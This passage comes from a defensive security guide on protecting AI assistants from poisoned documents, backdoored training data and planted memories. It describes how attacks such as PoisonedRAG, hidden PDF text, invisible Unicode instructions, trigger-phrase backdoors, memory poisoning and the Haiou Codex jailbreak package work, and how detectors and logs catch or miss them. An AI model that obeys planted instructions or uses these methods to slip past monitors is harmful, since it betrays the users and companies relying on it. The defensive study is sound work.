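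Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under its own key, so that an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only the keys for those three. This protection depends on cooperation, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for example through a court order, can read every event in it.

Setting a time limit for keeping logs is difficult because injected content can lie dormant. If the company deletes logs after 14 days, it loses the record of the price list's upload six days before the assistant drafts the payment change. Shah and Kathrotia say that conversation records must last as long as any memory derived from them. By the same reasoning, the company should keep ingestion records for longer than the file stays in the index.

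Companies can afford to keep small records for longer. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand take up about half a megabyte, not counting the full text. A company could delete most full prompts after a few months and keep the identifiers, labels and hashes. It could still trace a file's path but no longer read all the text the model had received. The Coalition for Secure AI advises settling these limits when designing the system. That gives lawyers time to reconcile privacy rules with record-keeping duties, which OWASP says can last several years.

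### Protecting the log from changes

A hijacked agent might edit the log on the attacker's behalf, so it should not have permission to change or delete its own records. Ordinary software should write those records instead of the model.

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old record breaks the link to the next and reveals the tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system, which adds further safeguards, detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests and added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. They also publish fingerprints of the log on a public blockchain, which helps when two companies dispute what happened and neither trusts the other's records. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

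A chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the software that runs the tools issues a signed receipt for each call. Comparing the receipts with the model's account exposes calls that the model invented or left out, but calls that bypass this software leave no receipt.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

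Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not explain the action. OWASP warns that it is "model output, not guaranteed internal computation". In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate links that the software recorded, links that someone inferred later and links that the agent declared. They consider declared links the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentioned.

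Experts disagree about whether to log this reasoning. The agencies' guidance reported by TechInformed lists it among the things to monitor, while Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and the provider may forbid customers to log it. Where a company is allowed to keep it, the reasoning can provide a lead, especially when the stated plan doesn't match the action. For example, the assistant might write on day 20 that the new account number came from the supplier's email, when the recorded prompt shows that the email contained no account number and passage 7 of the price list did.

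## Checking documents and training data before they are stored

A thorough check at an ingestion point takes time once per file instead of once per question. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that running one filter whenever a question comes in raised the time per question from 8.4 to 19.9 seconds.

A sensible order is to check the source, compare the visible page with the extracted text, scan for instructions, look for near-copies, and test which questions the document would answer. Software or a reviewer then decides whether to store the document.

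### Who sent the file and who changed it

Software can do the source check without AI by comparing the file's provenance label and hash with what the company expects. If a stored file's hash has changed since the last indexing run, somebody should be able to say who edited the file and why.

Public sources need more caution. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. A company that indexes a public wiki could wait a few days before taking in new edits, which gives the site's editors time to reverse malicious ones.

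Internal sources aren't safe either, because almost anyone can share a document with an office worker. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes two demonstrations by security companies. Zenity Labs used a single document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot give false answers. Noma Security shared one Google Doc whose hidden instructions made Google's Gemini search leak private emails and documents.

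Dates can be as unreliable as names. An old document can mislead a model even without an attacker or an injected instruction. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), outdated documents led GPT-4o to wrong answers on 16 of 66 items and Claude on 27 of 77. A rule that prefers the most recent document cut both figures to zero when the dates were correct. When the dates were wrong, a ranking method that used them never chose the current document. Software should therefore record the arrival time itself and treat any date inside the file as unverified. Even then, a preference for recent documents would help the attacker in the purchasing example, because the attacker's price list really is the newest document about that supplier.

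### Comparing the visible page with the extracted text

Next, software converts the file to text using the same extraction program as the live system, because programs don't all extract the same text. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, notes that a common extraction tool ignores text in a switched-off PDF layer, while ChatGPT can still read it.

Besides using white, tiny or off-page type, attackers can cover text with an image or supply a font that displays a blank shape for every letter. Writing a rule for each trick would be endless, so Murray compares the text with a picture of the page:

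1. The tool extracts each block of text and looks for wording similar to ten phrases on a list, such as "give a positive review".
2. If it finds any, it renders that part of the page as an image and runs optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from pictures.
3. It raises an alarm if the suspicious words are in the extracted text but missing from the image.

The tool found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one, mostly CVs and research papers. Across 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference, it raised three alarms, all false, for a false positive rate of about 0.09 per cent. It took 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

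The perfect recall probably overstates the tool's accuracy, because Murray found many of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the tool's list. A hidden line that gives only a new account number resembles none of those phrases, so the tool would never run OCR on it. For a supplier portal, a team could skip the phrase list and compare every block using OCR. This would take longer and produce more false alarms, since OCR makes mistakes.

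Another approach is to train a classifier on how the file draws its text. The detector in *CrackedPDFs* combines the extracted words with details such as position, colour, font size and whether the text is set to display. It caught 971 of 973 injected files (99.8 per cent) and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones (4 per cent). PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta that received only the extracted text, caught 25 per cent of the injected files.

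These were one-page PDFs from a single generator, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. When the researchers left acrostics, one method of hiding a message, out of the training data, the detector scored the injected file above its harmless twin only 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers also distrust the perfect score of a model that used only word frequencies, because it relied partly on markers that the generator had left in the injected files.

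A company could keep most invisible text out of its index by indexing only the text that OCR reads from the page image. But OCR sometimes misreads digits, which could put wrong prices or account numbers in the index.

### Invisible characters, metadata and passage breaks

Some hidden text relies on Unicode characters that take up no space (Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character). A zero-width space in the middle of "ignore" can defeat a keyword search, although a model may still recognise the word. Another group, called tag characters, includes an invisible version of each English letter, so an attacker can write a whole sentence that most screens don't display.

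Text normalisation converts such variants into a standard form before any scan. The usual Unicode method, NFKC, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, but it doesn't remove zero-width spaces or convert a Cyrillic "а" into the identical-looking Latin letter, so those need separate steps. The software can't delete every invisible character, because Persian, several Indian scripts and many emoji depend on some of them. It should count them, keep the original text and consider the document's language. For example, a run of fifty tag characters in an English price list would be suspicious.

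Metadata needs the same treatment. Document titles, comments, image descriptions and web page comments can reach the model without appearing on the page. The simplest protection is to leave out any field the assistant doesn't need.

Finally, the team should scan both the whole text and the passages the index will hold. Practical systems often cut documents at a set number of words or tokens (*Confundo*, 2026), and a cut through the middle of an instruction could leave two halves that each look harmless.

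### Scanning for instructions

The normalised text then goes to a detector, usually a model trained to recognise instructions aimed at an AI system. The detector catches careless attacks with little compute and would probably catch the price list, which contains instructions for AI systems on what to do with the new account number.

A detector that looks for injected instructions can miss harmful documents that contain none. In Jin and colleagues' tests, one detector missed 98 per cent of the documents from PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack that works by making false statements.

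### How five documents can outweigh millions

In the PoisonedRAG attack, Zou and colleagues choose a question and a false answer, for example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". They then write a text that must meet two conditions. The software must select the text when somebody asks the question (the retrieval condition), and a model given only this text must produce the false answer (the generation condition).

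They write one part of the text for each condition and join the parts. The first part resembles the question, so its embedding is close to the question's. The second part states the false answer convincingly.

A large index gives little protection. If the software passes the five best-matching texts to the model, and five of the attacker's texts score higher than any genuine one, the model receives only the attacker's texts. With five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer for 97 per cent of the target questions, even though the attacker had no access to the retrieval software.

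That result came from one collection and an earlier generation of models. When Jin and colleagues repeated this version of the attack on six collections, it succeeded on 53 per cent of questions on average. The figure ranged from 10 to 97 per cent, so a company can't tell from published averages how vulnerable its own index is.

Attackers now need fewer documents to poison a retrieval system. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that plants one text per question and outperforms earlier attacks. *DenialRAG* (2026) also uses a single document, and the five defences it tests all operate after that document is in the index. The planted text can do harm even if the model's answer doesn't rely on it. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a document that resembles the question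 can push genuine evidence out of the results.

### Looking for near-copies and unusual embeddings

An attacker who plants five texts for the same question usually ends up with five similar texts. Jin and colleagues use this to find them, without looking for instructions at all:

1. Software computes an embedding for every document and links each document to the ten most similar ones.
2. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores in a sample of these links. It keeps only links that score more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.
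3. It flags every group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another.

The method flagged about 1.9 per cent of harmless documents. The table gives its recall against four versions of PoisonedRAG, averaged over the six collections, and the attack's success rate before and after the software removed the flagged documents.

| Version of the attack | Recall | Success before removal | Success after removal |
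|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacker doesn't know the retrieval software | 94% | 53% | 8% |
| Attacker knows the retrieval software | 66% | 58% | 30% |
| Attacker has a model reword the texts to differ | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Attacker knows the software and the detector, and optimises against both | 4% | 39% | 37% |

The last row shows the worst case, which requires an attacker with detailed knowledge of the company's system. A much simpler evasion is to plant only one or two documents per question, too few to form a group of three. In one collection, cutting the number from five to two reduced the attack's success rate from 42 to 29 per cent. Many attackers would accept the lower success rate, and the newer single-document attacks may avoid it.

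With a false positive rate of 1.9 per cent, the method flagged about 48,000 harmless documents in the collection of 2.68 million. Removing them barely affected the answers, because these public collections repeat the same facts in many places. But a company's index may hold the only copy of a contract. It's also likely to contain many harmless near-copies, such as price lists that a supplier produces every month from one template. Flagged documents should therefore go to review instead of being deleted.

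How many planted documents the method misses depends heavily on the embedding model. On one collection, it missed 10 per cent with one model and 93 per cent with another. A team should test this check on documents it has planted itself before relying on it.

Looking for a single document with an odd embedding is less promising. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) shows that poisoned documents have embeddings close to that of the question they target. Relevant documents do too, so closeness alone can't distinguish poisoned documents from relevant ones.

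### Testing which questions a new document would dominate

A planted document has to appear in search results to have any effect, so a team can test for planted documents by running searches and checking the results. Habler and colleagues look for hubs, which are items that appear in the results for an unusually large number of unrelated queries. In an earlier image-search experiment they cite, one planted hub was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 queries.

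The scanner runs 10,000 sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the top 20, giving more weight to higher positions. It compares each item's weighted count with the median, because a few extreme hubs would distort an average. It also checks whether an item appears across unrelated topics and whether it keeps appearing when the queries change slightly.

In two collections of about 5,000 images, each with ten planted hubs, the ten highest-scoring items included nine hubs and one harmless image, a false positive rate of about 0.02 per cent. The top twenty included all ten hubs and ten harmless images, a rate of about 0.2 per cent. In a million real web passages with no planted hubs, the items selected for review all scored below 10, while planted hubs in the other tests scored between 13 and 17.

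Hubs aimed at a single topic are harder to find. When ten of them competed with 15 harmless items that were popular across all topics, the harmless items filled the whole review list. A scan restricted to the right topic found all ten.

The purchasing assistant's price list is narrower still, since it matters only for questions about one supplier. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner may miss attacks that affect few searches, and they leave scanning during indexing for future work. A team can build a smaller test of its own by listing the questions where a wrong answer would do the most damage, such as those about bank accounts, contact details and refund rules. It then runs them on a private copy of the index, with and without the new document.

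*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) provides two useful measures for this test: the document's rank in the results, and the gap between its similarity score and that of the best genuine document. For example, a person should review a price list that ranks first for a question about bank accounts.

The team can also use the generation condition as a test. It gives a model the question with only the new document as context, then compares the answer with the company's records. If the model replies with an account number that isn't in the payment system, the team doesn't store the document. This works however the attacker hid or worded the text. The model should have no tools during the test, because the document may contain a command.

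### Admit, quarantine or label

OWASP recommends rules for choosing between taking no action, responding automatically and asking a person to investigate. At an ingestion point, these roughly correspond to admitting a file, admitting it with a low-trust label and quarantining it.

Some findings justify quarantine on their own, such as a hidden paragraph or an answer that contradicts a company record. Weaker findings, such as a group of near-copies from a known supplier with nothing else wrong, might justify only a label.

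A quarantined file stays in a store the assistant can't search. The software keeps the original file, the extracted text, an image of each page, the delivery record and the reason for the alarm. It should hold back the whole file, even if only one passage looks suspicious, and list other recent uploads through the same link. Somebody has to be responsible for the queue and clear it quickly. If a price list stays in quarantine for a week, a buyer will ask the supplier to email it, and the same text will reach the assistant through the mailbox.

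Careful reading is a poor way to detect injected documents. In a test reported in *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten people with experience in language research judged 600 documents. They flagged 83 per cent of the texts from an older attack that produces clumsy wording and 57 per cent of those from PoisonedRAG, but only 15 per cent of those from a newer attack that produces fluent text. Reviewers therefore need to check the content against other sources. For example, a reviewer who sees a new account number should phone the supplier on a number the company already has.

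A low-trust label suits files that the company needs but can't verify. The assistant can quote valve prices from a file labelled "external", but software prevents it from using the file's account number in a payment draft. The label limits how the assistant can use the text, but a buyer can still believe a false delivery date quoted from the file.

Teams should recheck stored files whenever they improve their detector. Otherwise, a document with injected content that the older version missed can stay in the index for years.

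### The price list at every check

The table shows how the checks handle the attacker's price list and a variant in which the attacker prints one ordinary sentence on page 3, "Please note our new bank details", followed by the account number.

| Check | Price list with hidden commands | Price list with a visible false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Passes, because the upload link belongs to the supplier | Passes for the same reason |
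| Visible page against extracted text | Caught if the software compares every block | Passes, because people and the model see the same text |
| Instruction scan | Probably caught | Passes, because it contains no instruction to an AI system |
| Near-copies | Possibly caught, because all four pages repeat the hidden text | Passes |
| Test questions | Caught if they cover bank accounts | Caught if they cover bank accounts |
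| Decision | Quarantine | Quarantine and a phone call to the supplier |

Only the test questions catch the visible sentence, and they do so only because the payment system has the correct account number. If the supplier really had changed banks, the test questions would raise the same alarm, and the phone call would still be the right response.

Suppose the attacker, perhaps a competitor, writes instead that the supplier's delivery times have doubled. The company has no separate record of delivery times to check this against, so the file passes. The false paragraphs in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* are similar. They have a neutral, encyclopedic tone, repeat the question's key terms and leave out the correct answer. Scanning the text alone can't reliably distinguish such a paragraph from a true one, so the team should concentrate on facts that it can verify elsewhere and where an error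 would do serious harm.

### Why training data needs its own checks

If a team deletes a poisoned file from an index, the software stops retrieving it, but a model already trained on the file keeps what it learned until the company retrains it or returns to an older version. Poisoned content can also enter training data by accident. If the company fine-tunes its assistant by training the existing model further on past conversations, the day 16 answer containing the attacker's account number could become a training example.

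The main worry is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example. A model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some of the training examples, the attacker adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user. Afterwards, the model still corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito, unless the question begins with the phrase. Ordinary tests don't include the phrase, so the model's score on them doesn't change.

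### Why 250 documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

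The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing Llama's clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, so a company can't protect itself by diluting suspect data with good data.

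These results undermine any filter that raises an alarm only when suspicious text reaches a set proportion of the data. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, so a filter with a threshold of 0.1 per cent for one kind of odd text would miss it until it reached 260 million tokens. That is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study, and the attacker needed only 250. Random sampling would probably miss them too. If the training set held 260 million documents, a team that read 10,000 of them would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one of the poisoned ones.

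A useful filter therefore has to assess documents individually or look for features that a small number of them share. The 250 documents share a trigger, so software could search for rare strings that recur in otherwise unrelated texts. A filter that measures how predictable text is should also detect several hundred random tokens in a row. It would be less effective against documents that taught the model to give bad advice in fluent prose.

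Souly and colleagues didn't test any filters. They cite work in which a model learned a response to a secret prompt that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for that prompt would not find it. They also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

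### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A company that downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, but it can examine the model. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and tests which of these change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Even a scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models could raise no false alarms in a sample that small.

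The scanner is weaker when the bad behaviour varies. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

*ToxScreen* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its scan can recover a single-token trigger but can identify a trigger based on meaning only as a broad class. When the researchers planted "Joe Biden" as the trigger, the names of other US presidents set off the same behaviour in up to 97 per cent of attempts. This makes the backdoor easier to notice, but an investigator may not learn which phrase the attacker chose.

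Both scans work best with access to the model's internals. With access only to its answers, finding a trigger is mostly luck. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt, to see whether it will produce its own trigger. Across six models, this happened in 23 of 1,067 attempts, or about 2 per cent. The rate was 7 per cent for a Qwen model, while a Gemma model produced no trigger in 200 attempts despite having a backdoor.

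A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and the company should be ready to learn about poisoning later from someone else. The Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to keep inventories of their datasets and models. If a data supplier announces that someone tampered with a batch in March, the company should be able to use its inventory to find which models trained on that batch and which older version it can return to.

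## Checking what an agent writes to its memory and standing instructions

An agent can also store injected content itself. It reads a web page, saves a note about it and loads the note in later tasks. Nobody uploads a file, so the checks on incoming documents never run. Standing instructions carry a similar risk. Some agents load these text files at the start of every session and treat them as coming from the developer or user.

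### How a web page becomes a remembered fact

Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which a travel assistant browses the web and keeps memories between sessions. An attacker publishes a page of travel advice with a hidden paragraph near the bottom that instructs AI systems to remember "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. The browsing tool extracts all the text on the page, including hidden text, and the assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the attacker's company.

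Faizan describes a scenario with a short simulation and doesn't claim that it has happened to anyone. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, which covered the threat model in August 2026, cites measured success rates for MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user's questions plant misleading memories. Across three models, MINJA got its records into memory more than 95 per cent of the time and changed the agent's behaviour more than 70 per cent of the time. TechRadar adds that, according to a later paper, the test conditions were idealised.

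The month-long gap makes the cause hard to find. By then, the page may be gone, and the prompt contains only a short note that looks like the assistant's own knowledge. *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out that memory-retrieval software ranks memories by similarity to the question and never checks whether they can be trusted. A convincing false note can therefore rank as highly as a true one.

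An attacker can also plant a memory that stays inactive until it is useful. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one email plants a memory that activates when the user discusses a subject such as finance or health. The agent then sends private data to the attacker.

### Changes to standing instructions

Haiou is a free package that removes the safety restrictions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The security company Check Point found that it also changes the global instructions Codex loads in every session. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) reports that when a user types a common greeting, the agent's reply includes an advertisement for a gateway, a service that relays requests to AI models. Check Point calls this "prompt adware" and thinks the developer uses the free package to win customers for the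 paid gateway. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026), GitHub users had starred the package 403 times and copied it 77 times since its release in July.

Drimel's team did not see Haiou steal any company data and found no sign that the gateway is malicious. Users can easily see an advertisement, but they might not notice if the same kind of change biased an agent's technical advice. Security software may also miss such a change because it consists of ordinary sentences in a configuration file.

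*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the company Forever Security found an instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file told coding agents to install a known malicious package. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't establish how the file got there, whereas Haiou's users had chosen to install something. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code. Claude Code had recognised and refused an injected instruction in Check Point's tests of Haiou, so an agent that refuses one attack may still follow another.

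### Treating every write as an ingestion event

When an agent proposes to save something, software should check the text before storing it, as it would check a supplier's PDF. *MemSentry* (2026) does this by evaluating each memory operation before it takes effect. Inspecting the wording has limits, though. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that the subtlest poisoned entries look just like valid facts, policies or past experiences, which is why the agent saves them.

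The same paper describes a narrow write policy, in which the team decides in advance what the agent may store, as the simplest first defence. The purchasing assistant could store a buyer's preferred report layout but never an account number, which it would look up in the payment system every time. The software would then have refused note 31, "supplier has changed banks", however the assistant worded it.

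The software logs the source of anything the policy allows, along with the other details that OWASP recommends for memory writes. Faizan's design also records whether a user has confirmed the memory, and gives it a risk score. Wording such as "from now on" adds 30 points to the score, and so does a contact or supplier the organisation has never dealt with. A conflict with an existing memory adds 40, and a sensitive subject such as banking adds 20. Depending on the score, the software can reject the memory, quarantine it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user.

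If the purchasing assistant's memory already held the supplier's old account number, note 31 would score 60 for the conflict and the subject. Otherwise it would score only 20 and might pass, so the software should check for conflicts with company records as well as with other memories.

Faizan gives no test results for these weights, and the simulation shows how easily such a score can flag harmless memories. In the simulation's simpler scheme, each type of suspicious wording adds 25 points, a lack of user confirmation adds another 25, and the agent rejects any memory that reaches 50. The word "booking" counts as suspicious, so an unconfirmed note that the user "prefers booking aisle seats" would be rejected.

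Software can also sign each approved write with a keyed hash and ignore any memory without a valid one. In tests reported in *SMSR* (2026), this stopped every attempt to insert unsigned memories. Signing can't stop an agent from saving a false claim through the approved route, so the system also answers the question several times, leaving out a random selection of memories each time, and takes the majority answer. In 150 trials where the agent itself wrote the poisoned memories, the full system cut the attack's success rate from 65.3 to 5.3 per cent. The repeated runs increase the computation needed for every answer.

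### Asking a person to approve a lasting change

A simple rule is to hold a write for approval if the agent's prompt contained any text labelled "external" when the agent proposed the write. The software has to take that label from the trace because, as *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) also warns, the source of a note can be hidden when the agent writes it in its own words.

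For the same reason, the approval request should show the original passage and its source. A user may quickly approve "Remember the emergency booking provider?" but is more likely to hesitate at "A web page you have never opened says that ABC Travel Support is your company's official provider."

People who receive twenty approval requests a day will stop reading them. The team can require approval only for changes that affect money, access, contacts or standing instructions, and store the rest with a low-trust label and an early expiry date.

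### Comparing instruction files with a signed copy

Standing instructions change rarely, so software can compare them with an approved version:

1. A reviewer reads the instruction file as carefully as program code and approves it.
2. Software computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key that the agent's computer doesn't hold.
3. Before each session, the program that starts the agent hashes every instruction file the agent would load and compares the results with the signed list.
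4. If a file has changed or isn't on the list, the program refuses to load it, keeps a copy and raises an alarm.

The signature matters because anyone who can edit the file could probably edit an unsigned hash stored beside it. The check also has to cover every place where the agent looks for instructions. Haiou changed a global file outside any one project, so a check of the project folder would have missed it. The file in the Downloads folder was new and had no earlier version to compare it with, so only a rule against unlisted files would have caught it. David advises users never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control.

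The list should include skills and other third-party components, since these can change the agent's behaviour too. The agent should not have permission to edit any of these files. If it proposes a better instruction, a person can review it like any other change.

A valid signature proves only that the file matches what somebody approved. A reviewer who skimmed a long package and missed the line about greetings would have signed the advertisement too.

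### Expiry dates and checks at recall

Memories change too often to be checked against a fixed signed copy, but each one can have an expiry date. If unconfirmed notes from the web expired after 14 days, the note about the false travel provider would have expired about two weeks before the user's flight was cancelled. The expiry period should start when the outside text arrived. If it restarts whenever the agent rewrites or summarises the note, a false claim can last indefinitely. Expiry does not stop an attack that takes effect the next morning. It also deletes useful notes, so memories that a user has confirmed can last longer.

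Some memories do harm only in combination. One note might say that a broker now handles a supplier's invoices, and another might give the broker's account number. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that checks run when the agent saves a record can often stop directly harmful records, but miss harm that appears only when the agent retrieves several records together or when a trigger activates one. *MemSentry* describes another system, MEMSHIELD, that examines the memories retrieved for a task as a group and looks for signs of coordination, such as a burst of entries from the same writer.

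Software can also test what a memory changes by running the agent's next step twice, with and without the memory, and comparing the proposed actions before either takes effect. If the memory affects only the layout of a report, the agent can continue. If it changes who receives a payment or an email, the software checks the new recipient against company records or refers the decision to a person. The test should leave out all memories from the same source together, because if two notes make the same false claim, removing only one may not change the action. Running a step twice roughly doubles the computation, so the test makes sense only for actions with serious consequences.

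### What a log of tool calls can show

A cheaper approach would be to look for a pattern in the log of tool calls, which many companies already keep. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026), first posted in June and later substantially corrected, tested this. In the main attack, a document plants a false rule in the agent's memory. In a later session, the agent recalls the rule and emails an address the attacker controls. The detector receives only the names, order and times of the tool calls, not the contents of the memory or the recipient of the email.

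The result depends on what Leong calls retrieval observability, which is whether reading from memory produces a logged tool call. Some agents have to call a recall tool to read their memories. In others, the surrounding software chooses the memories and inserts them into the prompt, so the log of the agent's calls has no record of the read.

If the recall tool is the only way to get the attacker's address, the agent has to use it before sending data there. Leong found no exception in 289 successful attacks, which covered 87 scenario configurations, four models, two ways of searching memory, and two ways of leaking data (email and document sharing). Leong concedes that the result is almost true by definition. The attacks also include many repeats of the same scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 289 independent attacks would be. When Leong counted scenarios instead of attacks, the data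 in each experiment could not rule out an exception rate of between 10 and 35 per cent, and none of the planned tests met the target of 10 per cent or less.

The pattern disappears when software inserts the memories instead of the agent retrieving them with a tool. With GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 successful attacks that used a recall tool and none of the 57 that used inserted text. In a version of MINJA, a logged call returned the poisoned record in all 80 successful attacks that used a searchable store and in none of the 141 where software inserted the record. The MINJA comparison used too few distinct scenarios to meet Leong's standard for confirmation.

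In a further experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved a rule from memory even though the rule was already in its prompt. It did so in all 108 trials where memory held a copy, and in none of the 108 where it didn't. GPT-4.1 produced the same counts, although the order of some calls was uncertain. The experiment disproved Leong's first explanation for why models skipped the recall tool, which was that they already had the rule in the prompt. The instructions told the models to consult their memory, so these trials don't show what a model would do without being told.

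Logging memory writes helps a little. Of 28 successful attacks with no recall before the email, 24 included a logged save before it. But the same pattern appeared in 22 of 33 harmless sessions, and checking for it would have detected none of 53 attacks in which the agent made no logged call to save or read the memory. A company can make more attacks visible by logging the memories that its software inserts, which OpenTelemetry's conventions already provide for.

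### Why ordinary sessions raise the same alarm

In a test of 2,520 sessions, a rule that flagged any memory recall before an email caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks, or 98 per cent. It also flagged 40 of the 601 sessions in which the attack failed. Every session contained poisoned memories, so the test couldn't measure how often the rule would flag ordinary work.

Leong then ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models. The agents had to send the team a status email, and their memories held up to five ordinary facts, such as meeting times and deadlines. Leong used a trained detector with 19 measurements of the log, but on these sessions it behaved exactly like the simple rule. It flagged all 1,713 sessions in which the agent recalled a memory before sending, and none of the others. The detector therefore flagged 24.7 per cent of sessions when recalling was optional and 57.6 per cent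 when the instructions required it.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions are attacks. Even at the lower rate, the detector would catch 98 attacks and raise about 2,445 false alarms, so only one alarm in 26 would be real.

The false alarm rate also varied with the model. Some models nearly always checked their memory before writing to it, and the detector flagged between 76 and 100 per cent of their harmless sessions. GPT-4.1 never checked first with a tool that looked up exact names, but did so in 33 of 40 sessions with a tool that searched by meaning. So a company can't assume that a false alarm rate measured with one memory tool will hold for another, even with the same model.

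A careful assistant should check its memory before acting, so the sequence "recall, draft, send" in a log isn't evidence of an attack. Without the recipient's address, an assistant that recalls a deadline and emails the team leaves the same log as a hijacked one that recalls a false rule and emails the attacker. The sequence also doesn't show whether a poisoned agent obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini each produced it in all 20 of their poisoned sessions but never sent anything to the attacker.

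### Information that separates the two

Adding the recipient's address to the check produced no false alarms in the first harmless sessions, because all of those emails went to colleagues. Leong then ran 200 harmless sessions in which the agent had to email a client, supplier or auditor, and the agent completed 129 of these emails. A check for outside addresses flagged all 129, and a check for an outside address combined with an earlier recall still flagged 58, or 45 per cent. After this result, Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the pattern to select sessions for a check of the recipient.

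The table compares two sessions in which the purchasing assistant emails someone outside the company. The first two rows show the information available to Leong's combined check.

| Detail | Ordinary session | Poisoned session |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Recall, draft, send | Recall, draft, send |
| Recipient | Outside the company | Outside the company |
| Source of the recalled memory | A buyer's message | A web page, unconfirmed |
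| Source of the address | The company's contact list | The recalled memory |
| Who asked for this recipient | The buyer | Nobody on the staff |

Filling in the last three rows requires a log that records each recalled memory's identifier, provenance label and text, along with the arguments of the send call and the user's request. Software can then check whether the address came from the memory and whether anyone entitled to choose the recipient had done so. Leong concludes that a useful detector needs this kind of information about content or intent, but didn't test such a detector, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

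A team that builds such a check should test it on several kinds of task. In the MINJA experiment with inserted memories, GPT-4.1 received the poisoned record in every trial, but the attack succeeded in all 60 trials that involved following up on a meeting and in none of the 60 that involved writing a compliance report.

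## Checking text before the model reads it

In an example Microsoft published in March 2026, a finance analyst receives an email with a link to an article on a trusted news site and asks an AI tool to summarise it. The page is clean, but the web address ends with a # sign and an instruction to summarise the article as highly negative. The tool copies the whole address into the prompt, so the model reads the instruction along with the article. Browsers never send the part after the # sign, called the fragment, to the website, so the site's logs don't record the instruction. A scan of the page can't find it either. The analyst gets a slanted summary that looks like any other, although the tool leaks nothing and runs no code.

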